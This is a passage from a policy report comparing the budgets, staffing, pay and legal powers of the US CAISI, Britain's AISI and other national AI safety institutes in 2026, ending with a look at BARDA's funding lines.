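The best example for this argument came the next month. On June 12 the Department of Commerce barred anyone who was not a US national from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. The department lifted the ban less than three weeks later. CAISI, which is part of the same department, appears to have tested the technology days before Anthropic switched it off, and Chris Fall, then its director, reportedly received a briefing on what it could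 do. By Transformer's account, however, the outcome depended on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and CAISI's tests had little influence. The government had found a legal power to take a frontier model off the market, but CAISI did not hold that power. A budget of $84 million could have allowed the center to write a more thorough assessment, but would not have required the advisers to follow it.

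### Access to models

AISI has a much larger budget, but it also lacks regulatory power and depends on developers' goodwill for access to models. In April 2026 it was the only government organization outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI for testing, although similar American organizations received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. Both decisions fell in the same British financial year, so AISI's annual budget can hardly explain the difference.

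Even when AISI gets a model, it may learn little about how the developer made it. The institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how top models are trained and created. Both could be true if companies share more with AISI than with the public but withhold the details of training. Without those details, a tester has to infer from the model's behavior what the developer may already know.

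The June ban showed that a foreign government can cut off access too. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the ban covered security specialists in allied countries. In a press release on a paper about the episode, the University of Surrey recommended that countries seek guarantees of access from other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Governments would have to negotiate such guarantees, and no plausible increase in AISI's budget could replace them.

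### The American center's leadership and reports in 2026

The American center lost two directors in four months. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and removed him within days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder account from the Department of Commerce, which said it decided against Burns while he was still completing the paperwork to join, and chose Fall instead.

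Fall resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). A department official said the appointment had been interim from the outset (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). If so, the resignation is weaker evidence of turmoil than it looks, but the center had no long-term leader even while Fall was there. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the center's acting director. Officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but the center still had no permanent head in November.

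The center also published less. On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the June executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Politicians in both parties objected. Budd asked the White House to let the center publish where possible, so that it could help American researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. In August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that the center's latest reports on Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to study both and publish findings "as appropriate".

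The center still publishes some research, although an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November said it had "stopped publishing its research". Since then, NIST has posted assessments of three Chinese models, advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. One of the assessments, by CAISI (2026), found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The pause seems to have mainly affected research on American models, which most Americans use and which the center's agreements with developers cover. British practice is not fully open either, since AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

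The center's work still has some value during the pause because officials can read the results in private. But the pause removes one of the few ways a body without legal powers can influence developers, who have more reason to fix a fault if their customers will read about it.

### The move toward the White House

Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center, according to a report in The Information that Reuters summarized in October. The three CAISI officials due to move would report to them. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Department of Commerce and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. Moving them closer would address Transformer's complaint that in June the people with the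 test results were too far from those in power.

Critics told the Associated Press that they feared political interference, with officials altering or playing down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could raise the center's profile and perhaps its funding. The second view has some merit, since Kratsios already favors more resources for the center and a request from an official close to the president may carry weight. But the administration had asked for a larger budget before the plan to move staff became public, and Congress still decides the funding. The June order also shows that White House attention can shrink the center's role, since it moved the classified tests of hacking ability to other agencies.

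### Which limits money can ease

The British institute, AISI, is the best evidence against treating money as secondary. Like CAISI, it lacks regulatory powers, and it had an interim director from September 2025 well into 2026. Yet Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had. AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

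That comparison covers only a few models, and CAISI may have reported faults privately. AISI also has advantages besides money, including close ties to the prime minister's office and to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Still, AISI's record suggests that a well-staffed institute can be useful without legal powers. Developers have a practical reason to cooperate, because they can use its findings to repair their models, but the refusal over Mythos 5.1 shows that this reason is not always enough.

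A larger appropriation would let CAISI buy secure computers and hire more testers on the federal pay scale, but it would do less to raise each tester's salary. Paying well above that scale generally requires permission from Congress, which is why H.R. 9363 includes an exception for up to 15 experts. Even with permission, the government could not match the multimillion-dollar packages that some AISI staff gave up, so it would still depend on people willing to take a large pay cut for a few years.

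Removing other limits would require a change in the law. H.R. 9363 would write the center into statute, making it harder for an administration to abolish or sideline, and would order a study of whether it should leave NIST and have more authority. The draft Great American AI Act would move the center out of NIST and require large developers to hire a private auditor licensed by the center, though they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon, because the Department of Commerce's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

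These reforms would cost money. A center that licenses auditors would need experts who know frontier models well enough to tell a good audit from a bad one, in addition to those who run its tests. Legal powers would therefore make the present budget less adequate. The lack of those powers is a reason to pass a law alongside any large increase, but a poor reason to keep the center at $10 million until the law passes.

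## What the British and American institutes receive and employ

Congress allowed the American center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Other published figures for the center include $15 million, $27 million and $55 million, and those for the British institute range from £60 million a year to a total of £360 million. Most of the differences arise because the figures cover different periods or include different things. For the current year, the best comparison is £60 million (about $80 million) for the British institute and $10 million for the American center. This excludes the extra money the British government promised its institute in October 2026.

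### Funding by year

The table shows what governments requested, planned or permitted. None of the amounts is actual spending.

| Institute | Period | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | From April 2023 | £100 million ($134 million) in total | Start-up funding for the original taskforce |
| AISI | 2025–26 | £66 million ($88 million) | Planned allotment |
| AISI | 2026–27 | £60 million ($80 million) | Planned allotment |
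| AISI | 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year | Planned allotment |
| AISI | Period not announced | £120 million ($161 million) in total | Additional funding, October 2026 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Fiscal 2024 | Up to $10 million | Ceiling within NIST's appropriation |
| US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI | Fiscal 2025 | About $5 million, plus continued NIST funding | Half of a loan; full-year stopgap law |
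| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Ceiling within NIST's appropriation |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | About $5 million | Other half of the loan |
| CAISI, now CAISSI | Fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Budget request |

The American institute opened a month into fiscal 2024, so it had no budget for fiscal 2023. For fiscal 2025, Congress extended existing funding for the whole year instead of passing a new detailed spending bill for NIST.

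### Conflicting figures for AISI

The oldest British figure is the £100 million that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute that November. It was one-time startup funding, so it is a poor measure of the institute's annual budget.

In its research and development plans, DSIT (2025) allocated the AI Security Institute (AISI) £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. AISI's website advertises "£66m in funding per financial year", which is 10 percent more than the planned budget for 2026–27. The page probably predates the reorganization of July 2026, because it still describes AISI as part of DSIT.

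DSIT described the £60 million as enough "to maintain current operations". The sum stays the same for four years, so if prices rise by 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy about as much as £56.5 million does in 2026–27. DSIT's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation over the same period. Of the nine organizations and programs in its plan, only AISI and the British contribution to European Union programs were to receive less in 2026–27 than the year before. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative research, was to go from £184 million to £400 million by 2029–30.

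The £240 million is the total for those four years. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced it in June 2025 as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The government's Spending Review set day-to-day budgets for three years and capital budgets for four. DSIT counts research as capital, and its plan spreads AISI's money over all four years. The Civil Service World article describes other DSIT funding that runs for three years, so a reader could easily divide £240 million by three and wrongly get £80 million a year.

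The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI was "backed by" £360 million of government money, and compared this with the roughly $10 million that the American center would receive "this year". The newspaper gave no period or breakdown for the British sum, but it is clearly not an annual budget. It may represent six years at £60 million, though that is only a guess. It can't be the sum of the £240 million from the Spending Review and the £120 million announced in October 2026, because the article appeared five months before that announcement.

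The newest figure, £120 million, appears in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on October 24, as an "additional" investment for research, testing AI systems and developing technical standards. Koopman (2026) reported the same amount in *Budget 2026* four days later, when the chancellor, John Healey, presented the Budget. Neither source gives the years it covers.

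The £120 million is probably a total for several years. In its announcement, the Treasury specified "£10 million per year" for research on how AI will change jobs, but did not say "per year" about AISI's money. If spread over three years, £120 million would be £40 million a year, or two-thirds of AISI's planned annual budget, whereas it would be twice that budget if spent in a single year. Little of it is likely to reach AISI in 2026–27, because the Treasury announced it with only five months of the financial year left.

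DSIT set out a plan for £60 million a year before the government broke up the department. The later years of that plan could change again, because HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to a further spending review.

### Actual spending at AISI

DSIT warned that the figures in its research plan were a guide and might not match actual spending. The department wanted to be able to move money between years, take it back from programs that were spending too slowly and give more to those that were doing well. AISI might therefore have spent more or less than £66 million in 2025–26.

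AISI's actual spending is hard to find because of the way Parliament votes money to DSIT. The department grouped its AI spending with broadband, the Digital Economy Unit, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator, so even the exact amount spent by the whole group would be almost no help in estimating AISI's share. The group's capital budget rose 89 percent, from £238.3 million in 2025–26 to £451.1 million in 2026–27, mostly because of public computing for AI research and investments in AI start-ups. AISI's planned funding fell by 9 percent between the same two years.

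DSIT's (2026) annual report and accounts cover 2025–26, the department's last full year. In his opening statement, Emran Mian, the department's most senior official, reported that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and reached access agreements with the major developers, but he did not say what this work cost. The £66 million is therefore still a planned figure, although the year it covers has ended.

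The accounts for 2026–27 may be harder to compare. AISI was part of DSIT at the start of that year and was due to move to the Cabinet Office partway through, so its spending could appear in two places or under a new heading. The £60 million is also a research budget, so it may exclude overheads that the host department pays.

### The American center's $10 million, $15 million and $55 million

When Congress passes a spending law, it also publishes an explanatory statement that divides the law's large sums among smaller programs. The fiscal 2026 statement, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI.

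The statement sets a minimum of $55 million for all AI work at NIST and a maximum of $10 million for CAISI. The House Science Committee puts NIST's total AI funding for fiscal 2026 slightly higher, at $56.0 million. CAISI's share was at most 18 percent of either amount, and the rest paid for other AI research and standards work at NIST.

Congress also approved the money late. The fiscal year began on October 1, 2025, but the House passed the bill on January 8, 2026, and the Senate on January 15, after a record-long government shutdown. When CAISI learned how much it could spend, about eight and a half months of the fiscal year remained.

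IFP reached the $15 million total by adding half of the two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. The fund approved the loan before the Trump administration renamed the institute. The money was for building testing tools, testing models and their safeguards, and working out how federal agencies could adopt AI safely. The center's current duties are broader, but IFP included the loan because the center still does this kind of work.

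That made $15 million a reasonable figure for fiscal 2026, but it is out of date for fiscal 2027 because, on IFP's schedule, the loan ran out on September 30, 2026. If NIST has to repay the loan over five years, as agencies usually do, it would pay an average of $2 million a year. That would be a fifth of the center's $10 million if the center had to pay all of it, but NIST might cover some or all of it with other funds.

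NIST has limited freedom to make up the difference. IFP regards most of the agency's main research account as flexible, but the fiscal 2026 law barred agencies from shifting resources outside set procedures and required the appropriations committees' approval before they cut any program named in the explanatory statement. NIST could still ask to move money to the center, but it would have to persuade the committees that had just capped the center at $10 million.

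IFP suggests two other sources of funding. The Department of Commerce has a fund for one-time expenses that typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year across the department. The proposed EPIC Act would set up a nonprofit NIST Foundation, through which companies and philanthropies could pay for fellowships and joint projects. The foundation's money would let the center do more without appearing in its appropriation.

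### The $27 million request

The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, which appears to consist of the center's current $10 million, a $16.053 million expansion and $0.947 million of adjustments to NIST's existing AI funding. These three amounts add up to exactly $27 million.

According to the House Science Committee, about $11 million of the expansion would pay for testing American and foreign AI systems for their abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models, including work to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". The $11 million for testing is separate from the $11 million that IFP gives as the center's budget before the expansion.

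The center would receive all of the growth in NIST's AI budget, which would rise from $56 million to $73 million. The part outside the center would stay at about $46 million, so the center's share would rise from about 18 percent to 37 percent.

Congress had not approved the request by November 12, when the Senate committee was due to vote on its draft. When Congress is late, agencies normally continue under a temporary law at about the previous year's rate and can't start new programs. The center would then have to wait to expand, which is consistent with the $10 million a year that ABC News still reported on November 8.

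### Why published comparisons disagree

Articles about the same two institutes give different ratios because they use different budget figures. Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times the American center's, which matches £66 million and $15 million. The Associated Press report on ABC News described the American budget as about one-eighth of the British one, which matches $10 million and £60 million. A reader who mistook the £360 million in the New York Times for an annual budget would get a ratio of 48.

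The best estimate for the current year is that the British institute's funding is eight times the American institute's, since the American loan has ended and DSIT planned £60 million for 2026–27. If Congress grants the full $27 million, the ratio will fall to three. The additional £120 million for AISI would raise it again, by an amount that depends on how quickly the institute spends the money.

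### AISI's staff

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had "roughly 100 employees." AISI itself lists "100+ technical staff" and mentions its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so the two figures can't both cover the whole institute. Mian of DSIT also wrote that AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff. The newspaper probably repeated the technical figure or used a rounded total from before the latest hiring.

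AISI's total staff is roughly 110 to 117. IFP described its ratio of six to ten technical staff for each leader or support employee as in line with AISI's, so 100 technical staff would need 10 to 17 others. The estimate is probably low, because "100+" technical staff could mean 105 or 140, and IFP's count of support staff may not include everyone in AISI's policy and strategy teams.

AISI hires from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, had been the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chief scientist and research director had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Some staff are much earlier in their careers. Xander Davies, who led the team that tries to break through models' safeguards, was 25 and had attended Harvard before choosing the institute over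 a technology job in San Francisco.

### The American center's staff

The American center is smaller, but its exact size is less clear. The House Science Committee lists 34 new AI positions in the 2027 request, and IFP's costing covers the staff the center would need, but neither gives the center's current headcount.

The budget allows a rough estimate of staff numbers. At IFP's figure of about $350,000 for the full cost of an employee, $10 million would support 29 people and $15 million would support 43, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts. The administration's request comes to about $472,000 per new position, which probably includes some of those other costs. At that rate, $10 million would support 21 people and $15 million would support 32.

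Transformer's report that AISI had more than three times as many staff as the center suggests a similar figure. The center would have had at most about 33 people if Transformer was counting only AISI's 100 or so technical staff, or 39 if it was counting a total of 117. The center therefore probably employs between 20 and 40 people, and the 34 new positions could roughly double its size.

Borrowed staff could make the actual headcount higher. Federal agencies can lend each other employees and keep paying their salaries, which adds to the borrowing agency's capacity without adding to its costs. Agencies can also bring in people temporarily from universities and other outside organizations. IFP suggests that the center use both arrangements as a stopgap.

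ABC News reported that the center had "experienced departures" but gave no number. The known departures include the two directors who left in 2026. Reuters reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, so the center may also lose their daily work. They would be a tenth of its staff of about 30, and senior people are the hardest to replace. However, they might keep doing much the same work from the White House, in which case the government's capacity to test AI would fall by less than the center's headcount.

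### Pay

AISI pays up to £145,000 a year (about $194,000 at $1.34 to the pound) outside its senior leadership, according to The New York Times. The top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, the salary IFP used in its costing. The two governments therefore have almost the same pay ceiling for most of the people who test AI models, so AISI's larger staff is hard to attribute to a higher pay limit. These figures are before tax and don't account for pensions or the cost of living in London and Washington.

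Both governments can pay some senior people more. The £145,000 limit does not apply to AISI's leaders. In the US, IFP notes that NIST has special pay rules for senior scientists and can use another hiring route exempt from some ordinary federal requirements. IFP expects a larger center would need these for its senior researchers and team leads.

Neither government pays anything close to the multimillion-dollar packages that many AISI employees gave up. Someone who gives up $2 million a year for AISI's top ordinary salary takes a pay cut of about 90 percent. Matching the $2 million would cost a government as much as employing ten researchers at the present ceiling.

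People who enter public service can give up more than salary. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who helped found AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his shares after joining to avoid a conflict of interest, and so gave up any later gains as the company's value rose. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told The New York Times. Hogarth could afford this more easily than most, but employees with shares in the companies they test could face the same choice.

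The two institutes also differ in how they can spend their money on pay. If AISI had 100 technical staff, all earning the maximum of £145,000, their salaries would total £14.5 million, about a quarter of its planned budget for 2026–27. If it had 117 staff at that salary, they would cost about £31 million, or half of the budget, after applying IFP's multiplier of 1.8 for benefits and overhead. The true share would be higher if AISI has many more employees than that, and lower if most of them earn less than the maximum.

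On these assumptions, AISI has roughly £30 million (about $40 million) a year left for research grants, computing, outside experts and other costs, which is about four times the American center's entire appropriation. At IFP's cost per employee, 29 people would use up CAISI's $10 million, leaving nothing for computing time. AISI therefore probably has a larger advantage in resources for its researchers than in the number of researchers.

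## What AI safety institutes in other countries receive and employ

Canada and Australia fund their AI safety institutes at close to the American level, far below Britain's. Canada's institute began with an average of C$10 million a year (about US$7 million), and Australia's will average about A$7.5 million (US$5 million) a year over its first four years. The American center has up to $10 million, and Britain's AISI has about $80 million.

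Staff numbers are harder to compare. The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 employees, but most of them don't work on AI safety. Japan's institute has a small staff of its own and relies partly on people who work for other organizations.

The US dollar figures convert both Canadian and Australian dollars at a rounded rate of 70 US cents. Where the table has "not found", the government may still have published a figure, perhaps only in its own language.

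| Body | Latest funding | Staff | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Not found | Over 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (2026) | Part of the European Commission |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years from 2024; C$50 million more announced in June 2026, period not given | Not found | Office in a ministry, with its own funding; outside bodies run the research |
| Japan | Not found | About 30 (December 2025) | Secretariat inside a government-affiliated agency, with partner laboratories |
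| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9 million a year | Not found | Part of a ministry, with its own budget line |
| Singapore | Not found | Not found | University research center |
| South Korea | Not found | Not found | Part of a state-funded research institute |
| India | Not found | Not found | Central hub with partner institutions |
| France | Not found | Not found | Network of existing public bodies |
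| China | Not found | Not found | Network of existing institutions |

### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, which carries out the EU's AI Act, had more than 140 staff, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*. Virkkunen gave the total in reply to a 2026 question from Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who asked after the news about Anthropic's Mythos model whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

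The other 100 or so staff at the EU AI Office do a wide range of work. When the office had just over 125 staff, the European Commission described them as including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants as well as technology specialists. One of its six units handles regulation and compliance, and another covers "Excellence in AI and Robotics". The office has well over 100 responsibilities and can fine companies up to 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AISI has no regulatory powers, so it has much less need for enforcement lawyers.

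The safety unit is therefore a better match for AISI than the whole office. It has about 40 people, which equals the highest estimate for the American center but is less than half the number of AISI's technical staff. Even that count may overstate the staff available for safety work, since some of them probably work on enforcement too.

But the unit's testers have an advantage over AISI's, who have to persuade companies to cooperate. Virkkunen said that once the office gained its full powers in August 2026, companies would have to answer its requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models.

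The office has grown more slowly than its supporters wanted. About six months before the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models took effect in August 2025, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked on the act. He wanted more than 200. By the time Transformer reported on its hiring problems, the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of at least 160. Virkkunen later put the number at "more than 140", so the office probably hired fewer people than planned or lost some staff.

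A document from the Council of the EU describes a proposal to have the office oversee many more AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms and search engines. The office would also set up a scheme from 2028 for companies to try out AI products under supervision. If it hires people for these tasks, its headcount could rise considerably without adding anyone who tests frontier models.

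### Japan's borrowed staff

Japan founded its institute in February 2024. The secretariat sits inside the Innovation Platform Agency, which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with the host agency and four research organizations, according to a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). The four, which include the national research institute RIKEN, carry out joint studies with the institute and advise it. They presumably pay their researchers from their own budgets. The institute's executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings.

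Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* reported that a December 2025 draft of Japan's first national AI plan proposed a much larger institute. The draft called for the increase "immediately", and the institute then had roughly 30 staff, according to The Legal Wire. The institute's July 2026 presentation describes three teams (planning, evaluation and security) but gives no headcount, so it is unclear whether the expansion has happened.

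Japan's place in a ranking by staff is uncertain because its institute's presentation doesn't give the number of researchers borrowed from the four research organizations. With 30 people, the institute would be about the same size as the American center. If each organization contributed the equivalent of five full-time researchers, the institute would have the work of 50 people, probably more than the AI Office's safety unit, with no change in its own payroll.

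Japan's prime minister has indicated a much larger goal of around 200 staff, which JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* describes as comparable to Britain's institute, AISI. But AISI's count of its technical staff suggests a total of only 110 to 117. More than a year before *Post Election Japan*, Voss put AISI's staff at over 150. These higher figures may include policy and operations staff, whom AISI leaves out of its technical count. If so, AISI's lead over the other institutes is larger than the lower estimate implies.

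### Canada's two sums of C$50 million

Canada's institute, which shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American one, opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

In June 2026 the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) promised C$50 million to "expand the capabilities" of the institute, so that it could track emerging risks, do more technical research and evaluate models openly. This appears to be in addition to the earlier C$50 million, because the strategy uses the word "expand" and iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa's New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) counts the money separately from funds the government had already announced.

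The strategy gives no timeline for spending the new money. If Canada spends it over five years alongside the original funding, the institute will have about C$20 million a year while the two overlap. That is roughly US$14 million, more than the American center's current appropriation.

Much of the money for Canada's AI safety institute pays for people outside it. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister responsible, an office in the ministry handles policy and international work, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) manages research grants, and the National Research Council runs projects that the government chooses. The note lists ten short-term grants, two longer research networks and 13 government projects.

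A professor with one of these grants isn't an employee of the institute, and a university may still pay most of their salary. The office's headcount would therefore leave out many of the people doing Canada's AI safety research, and its budget would include their grants but not their full cost.

The research also covers more than dangerous capabilities. One of the two networks studies AI-generated material in the justice system, and the other studies how AI models treat speakers of different dialects. Some grants fund research on misinformation. AISI's remit excludes bias, so Britain's lead in testing for catastrophic risks is probably wider than one would infer from the two budgets. Some of the government projects, however, study autonomous AI agents and ways to evaluate models, which are closer to AISI's work.

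Adding the two countries' budgets together could also count some money twice. In July 2025 the Canadian institute signed a $1 million partnership with AISI to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

### Australia's small but permanent budget

Australia's institute opened in 2026. It has A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. The later funding has no end date, unlike the Canadian institute's five-year budget and the American center's annual appropriation.

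First-year funding was only A$3.5 million, Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget*. That leaves about A$26.3 million for the next three years, or A$8.8 million a year. The permanent annual budget after that is about 10 percent lower, even before adjusting for inflation.

David Pocock, an independent senator, asked at a Senate hearing why the institute would receive so much less than its British and Canadian counterparts. Dudley-Nicholson put Britain's budget at A$120 million a year and Canada's at $50 million over five years. Britain's annual budget is about 16 times Australia's, but Canada's is only about a third larger than Australia's, not counting an additional C$50 million that Canada added to its original budget.

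Tim Ayres, the minister in charge, replied that the institute had received "substantial investment" and was still recruiting. It will advise the government but will not regulate. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* sets out member of parliament Kate Chaney's case for giving the institute up to A$100 million a year. That would be nearly 13 times its planned permanent budget and close to Britain's level.

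### Singapore, South Korea, India, France and China

The other five governments built their institutes on existing organizations. Singapore designated a research center at Nanyang Technological University as its institute in 2024, and South Korea opened its institute that year inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. In early 2025, France formed a partnership that includes its cybersecurity agency and Inria, the national computing research institute, without creating a new legal entity. India's institute is a central hub that works with universities and other partners. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, links existing universities, laboratories and policy institutes.

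Even an official budget could be misleading for bodies like these. A French engineer who tests models may appear only in the cybersecurity agency's accounts, so the network's own budget could be close to zero even if the government spent millions on the work.

Membership in the international network of AI safety institutes does not reliably indicate how much funding a country provides. In July 2026 the network had ten members, which included Kenya but not China or India. Australia was helping to lead the network's research on AI-generated content by July 2025, four months before its government announced plans for an institute.

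### Britain at the top

Britain has the largest known budget in absolute terms, with planned spending about eight times the American center's. The American, Canadian and Australian budgets are each roughly US$5 million to US$10 million a year, excluding Canada's new funding. AISI's technical staff alone is more than twice the size of the AI Office's entire safety unit. Some budgets are missing, most notably those of the EU and China, so there could be another large spender.

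The United States spends much less per resident on its AI safety center than Britain, Australia or Canada spend on their institutes. Britain plans to spend about $1.16 per resident in 2026–27, Australia and Canada average 17 to 19 cents, and the United States spends about 3 cents. The administration's $27 million request would raise the American figure to 8 cents, still less than half of Canada's. At Canada's original rate per resident, the American center would have about $58 million a year.

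Population is an imperfect basis for comparison, because testing a model costs about as much in Ottawa as in Washington. A small country can also use what larger institutes learn and concentrate on gaps in their work. When Singapore and Britain led joint tests of models in several languages, Canada contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The United States has less reason to rely on others, since most leading developers are American, and it could afford far more than Canada or Australia. It led the creation of the international network in 2024, but by July 2026 Britain was coordinating it.

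## What BARDA and DTRA receive and what the money buys

BARDA and DTRA both have much larger budgets than any AI safety institute. Congress gave BARDA $2,208 million for fiscal 2026, and most of it pays outside organizations to develop, make and supply medical products. BARDA itself has 268 full-time equivalent (FTE) staff. DTRA, by contrast, sends out its own inspectors and trainers, and its research directorate alone has more people than BARDA. DTRA's money comes from four Pentagon accounts, including Cooperative Threat Reduction, which received $282.8 million for fiscal 2026.

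One law set the fiscal 2026 budgets of both BARDA and DTRA. President Trump signed it on February 3, 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, four months into the fiscal year. COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports that the package covered the health and defense departments, among others, and that the House passed it after a brief partial government shutdown. Like the American AI center, both agencies therefore began the fiscal year without knowing how much they would get.

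### BARDA's three budget lines

BARDA belongs to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that prepares for epidemics and disasters. The table's figures come from ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), which explains its fiscal 2027 budget request to Congress. The Strategic National Stockpile, in the last row, is a separate ASPR program that stores medical supplies and ships them in an emergency.

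| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced research and development | 950 | 1,015 | 1,015 | 1,050 | 760 |
| Project BioShield | 820 | 825 | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Pandemic influenza | 328 | 328 | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| BARDA total | 2,098 | 2,168 | 2,148 | 2,208 | 1,793 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 965 | 980 | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The advanced research and development line pays for the late-stage testing a product must pass before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will approve it. The work covers 17 threats identified by the Department of Homeland Security, including anthrax, smallpox, nerve agents and radiation. By January 2026 the FDA had approved, licensed or cleared 109 products that BARDA had supported, some of them with money from the influenza line or emergency funds.

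Project BioShield takes over when a product is close to approval. It pays for the last trials, the license and the government's first purchase, which guarantees the manufacturer a customer. BARDA has invested in 39 products this way since 2007. ASPR gives two different figures for how many have reached the stockpile or a reserve that the manufacturer keeps for the government, 27 in its text and 34 in its table of results.

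Several of the newest BioShield products also have ordinary medical uses. Those licensed since 2024 include two antibiotics for resistant infections, a treatment for severe burns in children, and a freeze-dried smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox. BARDA looks for such products because hospitals that buy a drug for everyday use help keep its manufacturer in business. Some biodefense companies therefore have customers besides the government, as AI companies do.

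BARDA spends part of its influenza budget on pandemic readiness. It has contracts with makers of seasonal flu vaccines so that they can switch to a pandemic strain, and it helps maintain a year-round supply of the eggs that some of them use to grow the virus. In fiscal 2025, American factories could have produced enough antigen, the active ingredient, for 660 million doses within six months of receiving a candidate virus. BARDA also ordered more vaccine against H5N1 bird flu, which has infected more than 70 people in the United States since spring 2022.

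Of the $308 million for influenza, $280 million never expires. BARDA can hold that money until a dangerous strain appears, so its appropriation for a year may differ a good deal from what it spends that year.

### Requests and appropriations

The administration requested $1,783 million for BARDA for fiscal 2026, and Congress provided 24 percent more. ASPR as a whole received $3,693 million, more than the $2,826 million requested and more than the amount in either the House or Senate version of the bill.

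For fiscal 2027 the administration again asked for less, with a request that would cut BARDA by $415 million, or 19 percent, on a like-for-like basis. The request is a poor forecast of what BARDA will receive. Its proposed $125 million cut to Project BioShield repeats one from the year before, when Congress raised the fund's budget instead. According to R&D World, the House's bill for 2027 would again increase BioShield, as well as the stockpile, although it would cut ASPR by $44 million overall.

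ASPR's summary shows advanced research and development falling 38 percent, from $1,050 million to $654 million, but $106 million of that drop is a bookkeeping change. The administration wants to move most of ASPR's salaries and central costs, including BARDA's, into a new line called Program Management and Operations. The cut to the program itself is $290 million, or 28 percent. The table above adds the salaries back.

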